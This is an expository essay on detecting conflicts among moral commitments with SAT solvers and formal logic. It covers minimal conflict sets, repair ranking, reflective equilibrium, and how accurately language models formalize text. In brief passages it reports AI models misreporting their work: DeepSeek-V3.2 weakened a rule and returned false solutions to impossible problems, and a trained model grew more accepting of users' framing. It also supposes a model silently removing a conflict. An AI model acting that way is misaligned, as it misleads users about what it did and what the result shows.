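A *bridge premise* is a factual statement without which two moral commitments do not conflict. Ana's three moral commitments can all be true together, for example if she never promised to attend the dinner. C1 then gives her no duty to go, which agrees with C3, and C2 can still require her to help the cyclist. Adding F1, the fact that she did promise, makes C1 conflict with C3. The conflict between C1 and C2 depends on F1, F2 and F3, as well as KD's principles about obligation. If the hospital had been next door to the restaurant, Ana might have managed both, which would have made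 F3 false.

A solver can find these dependencies without knowing the facts. For example, C1 and C3 together entail ¬p, that Ana did not promise. Nobody can learn from their moral views whether she did, so the entailment identifies a fact that could make C1 and C3 conflict. In general, moral commitments conflict given certain facts exactly when the commitments entail that those facts are not all true.

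### Three kinds of conflict

| Finding | What the solver tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent whatever the facts | Are the commitments unsatisfiable on their own? | "Ana ought to have attended" and C3 |
| Inconsistent given the actual facts | Are they unsatisfiable together with what really happened? | C1 and C3, given F1 |
| Inconsistent in some possible situation | Are there possible facts that would make the principles unsatisfiable? | C1 and C2, even on an evening when nobody gets hurt |

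If someone's moral commitments are inconsistent whatever the facts are, they have to give one of them up. If the conflict depends on the actual facts, they can also reconsider their beliefs about those facts. A conflict that arises only in some other possible situation is less pressing, because all the principles can be true in the actual one.

Some philosophers want moral principles to rule out possible conflicts as well. Under Sayre-McCord's definition of consistency in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, a theory must not produce conflicting directives "even in principle". "Always keep your promises" fails this standard on its own, because someone could make two promises that clash. Sayre-McCord says it would fail even if God had arranged the world so that promises never clashed, because God's planning, not the theory, would have prevented the conflicts. He does not recommend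 the standard, however, and argues that requiring our working theories to be coherent guarantees that they will be wrong.

Almost everyone's principles conflict in some conceivable situation, so a report that listed every possible conflict would be long and mostly useless. It makes more sense to check situations the person expects to face. This check should leave out verdicts on particular cases, such as C3, which is about what Ana did on one evening. Someone who accepts C3 has not taken a view on what Ana would owe her host in other circumstances.

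General principles need extra care because they can conflict and still be jointly satisfiable. For example, "Every breach of promise is wrong" conflicts with "No breach of promise that saves a life is wrong". If B(x) means that x is a breach of promise, S(x) that x saves a life and W(x) that x is wrong, the obvious formulas are ∀x(B(x) → W(x)) and ∀x((B(x) ∧ S(x)) → ¬W(x)). A solver returns "satisfiable" because both formulas are true if no breach of promise ever saves a life. The translator can expose the conflict by adding a hypothetical breach of promise that saves a life.

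### Marcus's test

Marcus's 1980 definition, which C1 and C2 satisfy, is much less demanding than Sayre-McCord's. It requires only that people in some possible world could always follow every rule. Payette (2018), in *Normative Inconsistency*, explains that Marcus modelled this on logical consistency, where a set of sentences is consistent if some possible world makes them all true. She chose "obeyable" instead of "obeyed" to distinguish breaking a rule through weakness from being forced by circumstances to break one rule or another. A world where everyone did everything they ought to do would have to be free of both kinds of failure, and she thought requiring such a world was too strong a test of consistency.

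The main objection, which also came up with Ana, is that passing the test gives no guidance to someone who faces a conflict. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, uses the example of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences but must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The two rules pass Marcus's test because there could be a world where clients never commit perjury, but this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied on the stand. McConnell accepts that the lawyer's rules are consistent and concludes that philosophers who worry about dilemmas want something more than consistency. Payette similarly expects many moral philosophers to prefer a definition concerned with this world and the people in it.

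The test can also be too easy to pass. "Keep every promise" and "Break every promise" can both be obeyed in a world where nobody can make promises. The two principles about breaches of promise raised the same problem, and the same solution works here, which is to consider only worlds in which the rules have something to apply to. Marcus could reply that she proposed at most a necessary condition for rules to be morally binding, so passing the test was never meant to show that they are.

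There are intermediate standards. In *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules*, Charles Hamblin treats rules as dividing possible sequences of events into legal and illegal ones. As Payette explains, an agent is in a *quandary* when every available action is illegal. Some codes never lead to quandaries, and others lead to quandaries that people can avoid by choosing carefully beforehand. C1 and C2 fall into the second group, at least for conflicts between the two, because Ana could refuse to make promises or, less drastically, promise to come "unless something serious happens".

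A bridge premise can also connect the duties of two people. In McConnell's example, Sally and Frank have each promised their daughter a particular doll, and the only shop in town has one left. Each ought to buy it, but they cannot both do so. If a translator used KD's operator O for both duties, the solver would derive a contradiction, as for Ana. McConnell argues that the principles behind such derivations apply only to one agent at a time, because neither Sally nor Frank can choose what the two of them do together. A translator who agrees with him should give each person a separate operator.

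### The is–ought gap

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. The usual lesson is that facts alone never entail a moral conclusion. The bridge premise F1, for example, does not by itself entail that Ana ought to attend. C1 supplies the "ought", and F1 only shows that C1 applies to her. A bridge premise should therefore add facts without adding a new norm.

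Payette builds a similar restriction into his definition of when someone has violated a code. The violation must follow from the code together with facts stated without mentioning a violation. Otherwise, "a violation has occurred" could be one of the facts, and it would follow from any code. A translator can apply the same idea by checking that no obligation follows from the factual lines alone.

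Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that, in classical logic, facts entail some sentences containing "ought". For example, ¬p entails p → O(k), so from the fact that Ana never promised, it follows that if she promised, she ought to attend. This is harmless, because deriving an actual duty from that conditional would also require p, which is false. The check should therefore look for plain obligations like O(k) and ignore conditionals of this kind.

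A more serious challenge is that F1 may already contain a norm. In 1964, John Searle argued that you can derive an "ought" from the fact that someone said "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars". R. M. Hare disagreed. According to the website Moral Apologetics, he held that words like "promise" have meaning only within institutions and can enter a language only when people accept certain claims about how we should act. If Hare was right, anyone who describes Ana's words as a promise has already accepted part of C1.

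A translator can deal with this by splitting F1 into two lines, a fact and a rule. Payette represents norms with a type of rule that Searle proposed, "x counts as y in context C". Here the fact would be that Ana said "I'll be there on Friday", and the rule would be that saying this to a host counts as promising to attend. The person can then accept the fact but reject the rule.

### Moral claims that look like facts

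Even if Ana clearly promised something, people can disagree about what she promised. In his lecture *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, Ross describes a musician who has promised to put a new string on a friend's violin before five o'clock, but at a quarter to five the friend is dying. Ross agrees that the promise no longer binds, because both men had assumed the friend would be well enough to play, which made the promise conditional in spirit. Ana's promise may likewise have meant that she would come unless there was an emergency. If so, someone could hold C1 without exceptions and still accept C3, because Ana did not break the promise she actually made.

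Ross recognized that this move is open to abuse. He thought it would be dangerous to admit a condition that the promiser added secretly, or made up afterwards in their own interest. The violin case is different because the friend would have accepted the condition if the musician had stated it openly. The same test works for Ana, whose host would presumably have agreed to "unless somebody gets hurt", but not to "unless there's a good film on".

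F3 is also less factual than it looks. Perhaps Ana could have put the cyclist in a taxi and gone to dinner. People who say that she "could not do both" may mean that doing both would have been too risky for the cyclist, which is partly a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

In other cases, the supposed fact can be the main point of dispute. Suppose a person believes that killing a person is wrong and that early abortion is not wrong. If a translator adds "A fetus is a person" as a fact, the solver reports a contradiction. But "person" could mean at least two things:

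- *A living human organism.* The added line is then a biological claim, but the principle has become much more controversial. It now covers embryos left over from fertility treatment, for instance.
- *A being with a right to life.* The principle is then hard to reject, but the added line is a moral claim that the person has probably rejected already.

The contradiction is real only if someone accepts both the principle and the factual premise with the same meaning of "person". The translator can check this by replacing the word with its definition in both places, which would also catch arguments that use one definition in the principle and another in the premise.

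The 'fact' that a patient is competent mixes observation and judgment. Under English law, competence depends on whether patients can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. Doctors can observe much of this, but someone must decide how much understanding is enough. Some ethicists think the standard should be higher when refusing treatment would be fatal. Whoever sets the standard is weighing the patient's freedom against her life, so a file that contains only the atom "competent" hides a moral decision. It would be better to record the patient's understanding as a fact and the standard as a separate commitment.

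### Testing dilemmas from novels

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues stated the facts as an explicit premise in their study of literary dilemmas. A language model, Gemma-4 31B, wrote a premise P about the situation and two duties, D1 and D2. Z3 then tested whether P was satisfiable with each duty alone but not with both together. Of 185 candidate dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, 156 passed.

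The model's instructions probably account for part of this success, because they called for mutually exclusive duties where possible and suggested complementary formulas such as X and ¬X. Two duties written that way contradict each other whatever the premise is, so Z3 was partly confirming that the model had followed its instructions. Requiring D1 and D2 to be satisfiable together without P would catch these cases.

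The example in the instructions shows how easily a premise can go wrong. A man steals bread for his sister's starving child. The premise states that the child is starving, that the man has no legal way to get food, and that he stole the bread. D1 is that he steals the bread if the child is starving, and D2 is that he does not steal it. The example would fail the researchers' own test because D2 contradicts the premise even without D1.

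Deleting that line makes the example pass, but the lack of legal means still has no effect on the result. D1 requires theft whenever the child is starving, so the "dilemma" would remain even if the man could pay for food. It would be better for D1 to require that the child get food. The premise would then need to state that, without legal means, the child gets food only if the man steals. The conflict would then disappear if he could pay, as it should. The model's instructions to include "moral facts" in the premise also encourage the kind of mixture found in "competent".

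De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then trained a smaller model to argue about the dilemmas. When they reordered the options, the trained model changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, compared with 14.3% before training. "Consistency" in their title refers to this stability. The model's moral judgment did not improve, since it sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted users' framing more often and became worse at identifying the morals of fables.

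### Where the facts come from

The person whose views are being examined is usually the best source for what happened. Only Ana and her host know exactly what she said about the dinner. But people forget things, leave out awkward details and describe events in loaded terms. Someone who wants to keep C3 has a motive to remember the promise as vague. A language model may miss these distortions, especially if it readily accepts the user's framing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that when training rewards a model for reaching verdicts, the easiest premise for it to use is the one in the prompt.

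A knowledge base, or database of general facts, does not depend on what the person would like to be true. It might supply the fact that head injuries can become dangerous hours later, but it will not contain Ana's conversation with her host. Its facts can also have exceptions or be out of date. Its categories are another risk, because somebody chose them for a different purpose. If a hospital database classified a fetus as a patient for record-keeping, a translator who imported that category would also import an answer to a moral question.

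Language models are good at supplying facts too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that Ana cannot be in two places at once, but they can also leave such facts out. In the batch of 130 model-invented dilemmas, 20 failed because both duties could be satisfied together, and seven of those 20 had an empty premise. Models can also invent a fact because it would produce a conflict. Unstated premises in general carry the same risk, so the person should confirm any fact that a model suggests.

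### Uncertain facts

If nobody is sure whether a fact is true, the translator can treat it as an assumption to switch on and off. In Z3, this takes one extra command:

```
(declare-const p Bool)      ; Ana promised to attend
(declare-const O_k Bool)    ; Ana ought to attend
(assert (=> p O_k))         ; C1
(assert (not O_k))          ; C3
(check-sat)                 ; sat
(check-sat-assuming (p))    ; unsat
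```

The report can then state the result as a conditional: "If Ana promised to attend, you cannot hold both C1 and C3." This is more accurate than telling the person they contradict themselves, and it identifies the fact they need to check.

Conflicts that depend on several uncertain facts deserve more caution. The conflict between C1 and C2 depends on F1, F2 and F3, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is about 73%. The conflict between C1 and C3 depends only on F1, so its probability is 90%.

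People sometimes disagree about whether a moral conflict depends on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who wanted to fight the Germans after they killed his brother in 1940, but whose mother depended on him. Some philosophers think he was only uncertain about the consequences, and that he ought to fight if he could be sure of making a difference and stay if he would make very little. Others think his two duties were equally weighty and uncertainty was not the issue. A translator could check the student's principles twice, once assuming he would make a difference and once assuming he would make very little. If the duties conflict both times, learning more about the war would not have solved his problem.

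It is better to run the solver only after asking what Ana said to her host. A person who already knows that C1 and C3 conflict only if she promised may be tempted to decide that she never really did, because that would remove the conflict.

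## Locating a conflict and choosing what to revise

Deciding that Ana never promised would make the six sentences about her consistent, but so would several other changes. The result "unsatisfiable" doesn't identify any of them. A person could find the conflict by rereading six sentences, but someone with two hundred written commitments would learn only that they can't keep them all. They might also fix one conflict and find that the set is still inconsistent. Liffiton and Sakallah, in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, compare reporting a single conflict to explaining a leaking sieve by pointing at one of its holes.

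### Conflicts and the ways to remove them

A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* (MUS) is an inconsistent set of formulas that becomes consistent if you remove any one of them, so every formula in it contributes to the conflict. A *minimal correction set* (MCS) is a set of formulas whose removal makes the rest consistent, when removing only some of them would not.

In KD with closure under necessary consequence, the six sentences have two MUSes:

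- {C1, C3, F1}: the promise gives Ana a duty to attend, but according to the verdict she had none.
- {C1, C2, F1, F2, F3}: Ana has two duties and cannot fulfil both.

They have five MCSes:

| MCS | What the person would give up |
|---|---|
| {C1} | The principle about promises |
| {F1} | The belief that Ana promised |
| {C2, C3} | The principle about helping, and the verdict that Ana did nothing wrong |
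| {C3, F2} | The verdict, and the belief that the cyclist was in danger and Ana could help |
| {C3, F3} | The verdict, and the belief that Ana could not do both |

Every MCS has to include at least one member of every MUS, because any MUS left intact keeps the whole set inconsistent. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and the MCSes are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes. C1 and F1 are in both of Ana's MUSes, so removing either one is enough. Keeping both means removing C3 to break the shorter conflict and one of C2, F2 or F3 to break the longer one.

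Conversely, the MUSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes. A set that hits {C1} and {F1} must contain both C1 and F1. To hit the other three MCSes, it also needs either C3 or all of C2, F2 and F3. These two options give the two MUSes.

In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) proved a version of this result for faulty machines. One of his examples is a circuit of five logic gates that adds binary digits and gives the wrong output. The output contradicts the assumption that all the gates work. We can restore consistency in three minimal ways, by assuming either that one particular gate is broken or that both gates in one of two particular pairs are.

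Reiter withdraws only assumptions that particular gates work, and keeps the circuit diagram and the observed output fixed. A consistency check can likewise hold F1 to F3 fixed if the person is sure of them. The MUSes then shrink to {C1, C3} and {C1, C2}, and the only MCSes are {C1} and {C2, C3}. So the person must give up either the principle about promises or both the principle about helping and the verdict on Ana.

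An engineer can decide between diagnoses by taking another measurement. The closest equivalent for moral commitments is to ask about another case, such as whether a doctor may miss lunch with a friend to treat an emergency. Someone who says yes has a reason to revise C1 and keep C2. But that answer is another commitment, which they could also revise.

### How a program finds the conflicts

Belov, Lynce and Marques-Silva, in *Towards Efficient MUS Extraction*, describe a simple method based on deletion. The program takes out one formula and runs the solver on the rest. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, the formula stays out. If the rest is satisfiable, the formula goes back in. After one pass through the list, the remaining formulas are a MUS. For Ana:

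1. Without C1, the rest is satisfiable, so C1 goes back in.
2. Without C2, the rest is unsatisfiable, so C2 stays out.
3. Taking out C3 or F1 makes the rest satisfiable, so both go back in.
4. Taking out F2 and then F3 leaves the rest unsatisfiable, so both stay out.

The result is {C1, C3, F1}. If the program had started with C3, it would have discarded the verdict and returned the conflict between the two duties. When a report contains only one MUS, which one it contains can therefore depend on the order in which someone entered the sentences.

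Deletion takes one solver call per formula, so two hundred commitments require two hundred calls. With methods based on binary search, the number of calls is roughly proportional to k log m, where m is the number of formulas and k is the size of the largest MUS. If the largest MUS contains five of the two hundred formulas, that gives about 38 calls. Either number is manageable for formulas as simple as Ana's.

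To find every conflict, a program can use MARCO, an algorithm that Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*, present in detail. MARCO keeps track of which subsets of the formulas it has not yet classified. In its optimized form, it repeats these steps until none are left:

1. Pick an unclassified subset that is not part of any larger unclassified one, and run the solver on it.
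2. If it is unsatisfiable, shrink it to a MUS, for example by deletion. Every set that contains this MUS is also unsatisfiable, so cross them all off.
3. If it is satisfiable, the formulas left out of it are an MCS. Every subset of it is also satisfiable, so cross those off.

With the facts fixed, C1 to C3 have eight subsets, counting the empty one. MARCO can classify them in four rounds:

| Subset picked | Solver's result | Finding | Subsets crossed off |
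|---|---|---|---|
| {C1, C2, C3} | Unsatisfiable | MUS {C1, C3} | 2 |
| {C1, C2} | Unsatisfiable | MUS {C1, C2} | 1 |
| {C2, C3} | Satisfiable | MCS {C1} | 4 |
| {C1} | Satisfiable | MCS {C2, C3} | 1 |

MARCO works with any logic that has a solver, so it can run on KD as well as on propositional logic. The main difficulty is that the number of MUSes can grow exponentially, and twenty formulas can have up to 184,756. Liffiton and colleagues tested several algorithms on 300 benchmark problems. None found every MUS within an hour for more than 30 of the problems, but MARCO found at least two MUSes in 235.

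Some of those problems had millions of constraints, so a person's moral views should be easier to handle. But even a short list of commitments can have many MCSes. Previti, Mencía and colleagues note in *Improving MCS Enumeration via Caching* that the number of MCSes can also be exponential. Someone with ten unrelated conflicts, each between two commitments, can settle each conflict in two ways, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 MCSes. A useful report would list the ten conflicts and let the person work through them.

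### Why an exception is not on the list

Most people in this position would say that promises give way in an emergency, rather than abandon promises altogether or decide that nobody had to help the cyclist. That amends C1, so it isn't among the MCSes, which can only remove whole formulas.

The MCSes do show where an amendment could work. If weakening certain formulas restores consistency, deleting them would too, so they must include every formula in at least one MCS. With the facts fixed, therefore, no exception to C2 alone can restore consistency, but an exception to C1 might.

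A translator can also make the exception available to the solver by splitting C1 into two formulas that together are equivalent to it:

- C1a: (p ∧ ¬d) → O(k)
- C1b: (p ∧ d) → O(k)

C1a covers promises when there is no emergency, and C1b covers promises when there is one. The MUSes are now {C1b, C3} and {C1b, C2}, so removing C1b is enough to restore consistency. This leaves C1a, which is C1 with an exception for emergencies.

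The translator made the important choice here by splitting C1 at d. Splitting it by whether a good film was on would have given the solver an equally minimal deletion. As with exceptions in answer set programming, the person still has to decide whether to accept the result.

### Ranking the repairs

The simplest way to rank repairs is by how many formulas they delete, with fewer being better. Computer scientists call the problem of finding the largest satisfiable subset *MaxSAT*. With the facts fixed, the best repair under this ranking removes C1, because the alternative removes both C2 and C3. But the count depends on how the person wrote down their commitments. If they had joined C2 and C3 with "and" in a single formula, the two repairs would tie.

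Weighted MaxSAT takes a weight for each formula and minimizes the total weight removed. Suppose the person gives C1 a weight of 5, C2 a weight of 4 and C3 a weight of 2. C1 weighs less than the other two combined, 5 against 6, so the method removes C1, even though it is the commitment they are surest of. That may be reasonable if two less certain commitments can jointly outweigh a firmer one, but someone who gave C1 the highest weight might not have meant that.

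*Belief revision theory*, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s, can avoid such sums. It ranks beliefs by *entrenchment*, or how reluctant a person is to give them up. In a simple version, the person gives up the least entrenched belief in each conflict. With the same preferences as before, the person gives up C3 to resolve {C1, C3} and C2 to resolve {C1, C2}, and keeps C1. This is the opposite of the weighted MaxSAT result.

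One condition on entrenchment is that if a entails b, b is at least as entrenched as a. C1 entails C1a, so C1a is at least as entrenched as C1. The standard theory also applies to everything that follows from a person's views, not just to the sentences they wrote down. Someone who gives up C1 can therefore keep C1a even if they never listed it. This approach is closer to how people revise their principles, but it requires them to rank far more sentences.

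*Inconsistency measures* instead give each sentence a share of the blame. In one scheme, by Anthony Hunter and Sébastien Konieczny, each MUS carries one unit of blame, split equally among its members. With all six of Ana's sentences open to revision, C1 and F1 each get 1/3 + 1/5, or about 0.53. C3 gets 0.33, and C2, F2 and F3 get 0.2 each. The scores are a sensible guide to which sentence to examine first, but a high score is poor evidence that a sentence is false. F1 would score just as high if Ana had made the promise in writing. Broad principles also tend to score high because they apply to many cases and so have more chances to conflict with something.

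No solver can supply the weights or the ranking. The best source is the person being examined, who should give them before seeing the conflict. If a language model supplies them, the repair may reflect the model's moral priorities. Even the person's own confidence can mislead. If that person is Ana, C3 is a judgment in her own favour, and she may be too sure of it.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

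Deletion only removes commitments that conflict. Reflective equilibrium also involves looking for principles that would explain the ones that remain, and *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns it into a procedure that a computer can run.

Their model starts with a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, together with the arguments that connect them. A person has a set of commitments from the pool, which may contain hidden contradictions. They also have a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The theory's content is everything that follows from it. The model uses three measures:

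- *Account* is how well the theory matches the current commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail costs 1 penalty point. Each sentence that the theory entails but the person has not accepted costs 0.3.
- *Systematicity* is how much the theory entails in relation to its number of principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how well the current commitments preserve the initial ones. Each initial commitment that the person has dropped or now denies costs 1 point. New commitments cost nothing.

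Account and faithfulness are both 1 − (D/N)², where D is the number of penalty points and N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. Systematicity is 1 − ((n − 1)/m)² for a theory with n principles and m sentences in its content, so any theory with a single principle scores 1. In the paper's examples, the overall score is 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

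The procedure chooses the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that it always stops. In a simulation with 500 random sets of initial commitments, it ended at the highest possible score 95% of the time.

Ana's case is small enough to work out by hand. The facts and the rules of KD can determine what follows from what, so the pool needs only C1, C2, C3 and their negations. Given the facts, C2 entails C3, because a duty to help rules out a duty to attend. It also entails that C1 is false. C1, in turn, entails that both C2 and C3 are false. Two of the possible end states are:

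| Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | C2, C3, not C1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.989 |
| C1 | C1, not C2, not C3 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.956 |

The state based on C2 has the highest score, and the procedure reaches it from the original three commitments. MaxSAT dropped C1 too, but only because that meant deleting fewer formulas. The state based on C2 also explains why Ana did nothing wrong in missing the dinner: she had a duty to help.

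The model also differs from deletion in that it can add commitments. In one of the paper's examples, a person accepts four sentences, s2 to s5, and s2 contradicts s4. Deleting either s2 or s4 would restore consistency. Under the model, the person gives up s2 because a further principle, s1, entails the other three. The person also accepts s1, which was not among their initial commitments.

It can also discard a commitment that conflicts with nothing. In another example, the initial commitments are consistent, but the person drops one because the final theory doesn't entail it. No MCS would include that commitment, and many philosophers would object to losing it. A weight of 0.55 on systematicity also puts views with several basic duties, such as Ross's, at a disadvantage from the start.

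Beisbart and colleagues leave open who should set the three weights. If the method requires particular weights, nobody has yet said which. If each person may choose them, the model can fit more of the ways people actually change their minds, but it gives less specific advice. The model also has no weights for individual commitments, although the researchers think these would be easy to add.

The fixed pool may be the most serious limitation for a consistency check. An exception for emergencies can be chosen only if somebody has put it in the pool. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) reports that later formal models of reflective equilibrium have also used very simple sets of beliefs.

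### Giving the conflict to a language model

Some recent systems pass the conflicting formulas, usually called an *unsatisfiable core*, to a language model or a user. The core may or may not be minimal. *LTLGuard* (2026), which translates specifications into temporal logic, uses the core to explain the result to the user and as possible feedback for improving the translation. With moral commitments, giving the core to the model as feedback carries the same risk as returning `unsat` as an error. The model might remove the conflict before the person hears about it.

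*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for checking a series of answers from a language model. The program adds each new answer to the earlier ones and reruns the solver. If the set becomes unsatisfiable, the core shows which answers clash. The same method would suit an interview with a person, who could discuss a conflict while they still remembered why they gave each answer. The answer they give up need not be the latest one, though.

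In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) tested whether a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) helps a language model repair its own translation. Two models translated 77 scheduling, seating and similar problems into answer set programming. If a program had no answer set, the system found a MUS by deletion, treating the data as fixed, and returned it to the model. In a comparison condition, the system reported only that the solver had found no answer set.

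Fourteen of the problems had no solution, so the right response was to leave the translation alone. One of them asked for four points, all connected to each other, to be coloured with three colours so that connected points differed. Without the core, DeepSeek-V3.2 weakened that rule and returned a colouring in which two connected points had the same colour. With the core, it kept the rule and reported that there was no solution. Across the 14 impossible problems, it gave false solutions to 11 without the core and one with it. The other model, Gemma 4 31B, gave none in either condition.

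Sarkar attributes the difference to the core, but the message with the core was also the only one that told the model to leave the program unchanged if the problem was truly impossible. That instruction may explain part of the improvement. A moral consistency check needs such an instruction either way, because the model should change C1 only if C1 mistranslates what the person wrote. Otherwise, it should leave the contradiction for the person to resolve.

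## Measured error rates of formalization by language models

How suspicious a person should be of a model's version of C1 depends on how often models get such translations wrong. Published accuracy figures vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as success:

1. *The formulas run.* A solver or proof checker accepts them without an error.
2. *The final answer is right.* The solver's result agrees with the known answer to the problem.
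3. *The formulas match an expert's.* Somebody compares them with a reference translation.
4. *The formulas are faithful.* People, or other models, compare them with the original text.

The first two measures are easy to apply, but they overstate how good the translations are. The version of Ana's file with C2 reversed passes both, because it runs and Z3 returns the same verdict as for the correct file. Only a comparison with an expert's formulas or with Ana's own words would reveal the mistake. A consistency check also has only two possible verdicts, so guessing would be right half the time on a balanced set of cases.

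In their survey of translation into first-order logic, Brunello and colleagues report that most researchers who avoid comparing formulas directly test whether a prover can derive a conclusion from the formulas exactly when it follows from the English premises. They object that wrong formulas can give the right answer, and that a wrong answer doesn't show which formula is at fault. The 77.67% that Farjami and colleagues report for GPT-4o with KD is this kind of measure, since it is the share of arguments for which their system found a proof.

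Comparing a model's formulas with an expert's is a stricter test, but experts make mistakes too. Several later analyses found errors in FOLIO's formulas, even though experts wrote them and a prover checked that they gave the right answers. Some of the survey's researchers showed that such errors can substantially skew models' scores. Two correct translations can also use different symbols, so Brunello and colleagues recommend giving the model a list of symbols with their meanings, then testing whether its formula is logically equivalent to the reference. They conclude that the best reasoning models do well at this task. But the model doesn't have to choose the symbols itself, and they found no study that directly measures how well models do that.

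### A telecommunications code

Choosing symbols was the main problem in the study closest to moral principles. Horner and colleagues had models translate 22 passages of the Australian telecommunications code, all about handling complaints, into defeasible deontic logic. They then asked six questions about the results:

1. Do the rules cover everything in the passage?
2. Is the rule's syntax valid?
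3. Does the rule fit the meaning of the text, without inventions or repetition?
4. Are the obligations, permissions and prohibitions in the right places?
5. Does the rule have the right conditions?
6. Are the names of the atoms clear, and does the rule reuse earlier atoms where it should?

A rule's score is the fraction of questions 2 to 6 that it passes, and a rule that fails one of them automatically fails the later ones. A passage's *ordinary* success score is the average of its rules' scores, halved if the rules are incomplete. Its *strict* score is 1 if everything is perfect and 0 otherwise.

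One passage lets a company close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. The researchers' example of an incomplete translation has four rules permitting closure, one for consent and one for each clause, but no rule against closing complaints otherwise. Even if the four rules were flawless, the translation would get an ordinary score of 0.5 and a strict score of 0. The strict score is the better guide for a consistency check, because without the prohibition a solver could not find any conflict between the code and a company that closed complaints without meeting either condition.

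The researchers also compared the models' rules with 52 that experts had written for the same passages. With only a prompt, GPT-4o produced 47 rules, of which 32 fully matched an expert's in meaning. After extra training on 44 other passages, 36 of its 45 rules matched, which left 16 of the experts' rules without a counterpart. Every atom had the right deontic label. *PolicyKG* reports less success with institutions' policies, where a small model labelled 86.9% of rules correctly but labelled 22 of 75 permissions as obligations. It attributes these errors to the word "may", which can express either permission or possibility.

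Some mismatches with the experts arose because the experts' rules were incomplete. One sentence in the code requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with its timetable *or* want their complaint treated as urgent. The experts' rules covered only the unhappy customers, so models that covered both groups lost points. Experts also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. They agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common list of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

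To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers had one model choose the atoms and another use them to write the rules. Changing the second model made little difference, so they inferred that most errors came from choosing atoms. That is plausible, but it rests on 22 passages. Models given one passage at a time rarely reused atoms. For "the company can resolve this within 15 days", the experts used a single atom throughout, but the models invented variants such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`. A solver treats these variants as unrelated, just as it does the two atoms for Ana attending and missing the dinner.

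Showing the models the atoms they had already used increased reuse, but the models often applied those atoms where they didn't belong, and the researchers abandoned this approach. Putting all 22 passages into one prompt increased reuse slightly, but the models then merged facts that needed separate rules. Horner and colleagues suggest supplying only the atoms relevant to each passage, or merging similar atoms afterwards. A later version of the study adds a step for refining the rules and a more precise measure of completeness.

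The researchers left out the superiority relation, which specifies which rule is stronger, because these passages rarely needed it. This limits what we can learn from the study about moral principles, since Ana's case depends on that relation.

### Formulas that compile but are not faithful

Statements in textbook mathematics have more precise meanings than laws do, so it is easier to measure how many of their well-formed translations are unfaithful. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. They counted a translation as faithful only if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for agreement with the English. On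 59 translations by another system, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

For every system, more translations compiled than passed the full test. The gap was widest for an agent that ran on GPT-5.2 and could search for definitions and try out its drafts in Lean. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% passed. The reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test, and judged 54 wrong. So at least 27% of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful.

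Some of these errors are hard to see. One textbook statement is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean translation looks exact but omits an unstated assumption that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions without containing the identity, so the translated statement is false.

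Most of the gap between compiling and passing appeared when the agent could use Lean's error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, of which 45 passed. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The messages nearly tripled the number that passed, but they also raised the number that compiled and failed from 9 to 76. A high number of steps was a useful warning sign. With error messages, 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps passed, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

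Newer models do far better. In October 2026, the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, using GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-5.2 accepted each model's translations for 83.3% of the statements, compared with 20.7% for its own. It rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a closer review by two newer models found only four real errors among them. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the statements in training because the textbooks are publicly available.

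Four errors in 432 translations that compiled is a rate of about 1%, and the true rate could be higher. At a 1% rate, if errors are independent, a translation of two hundred commitments has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

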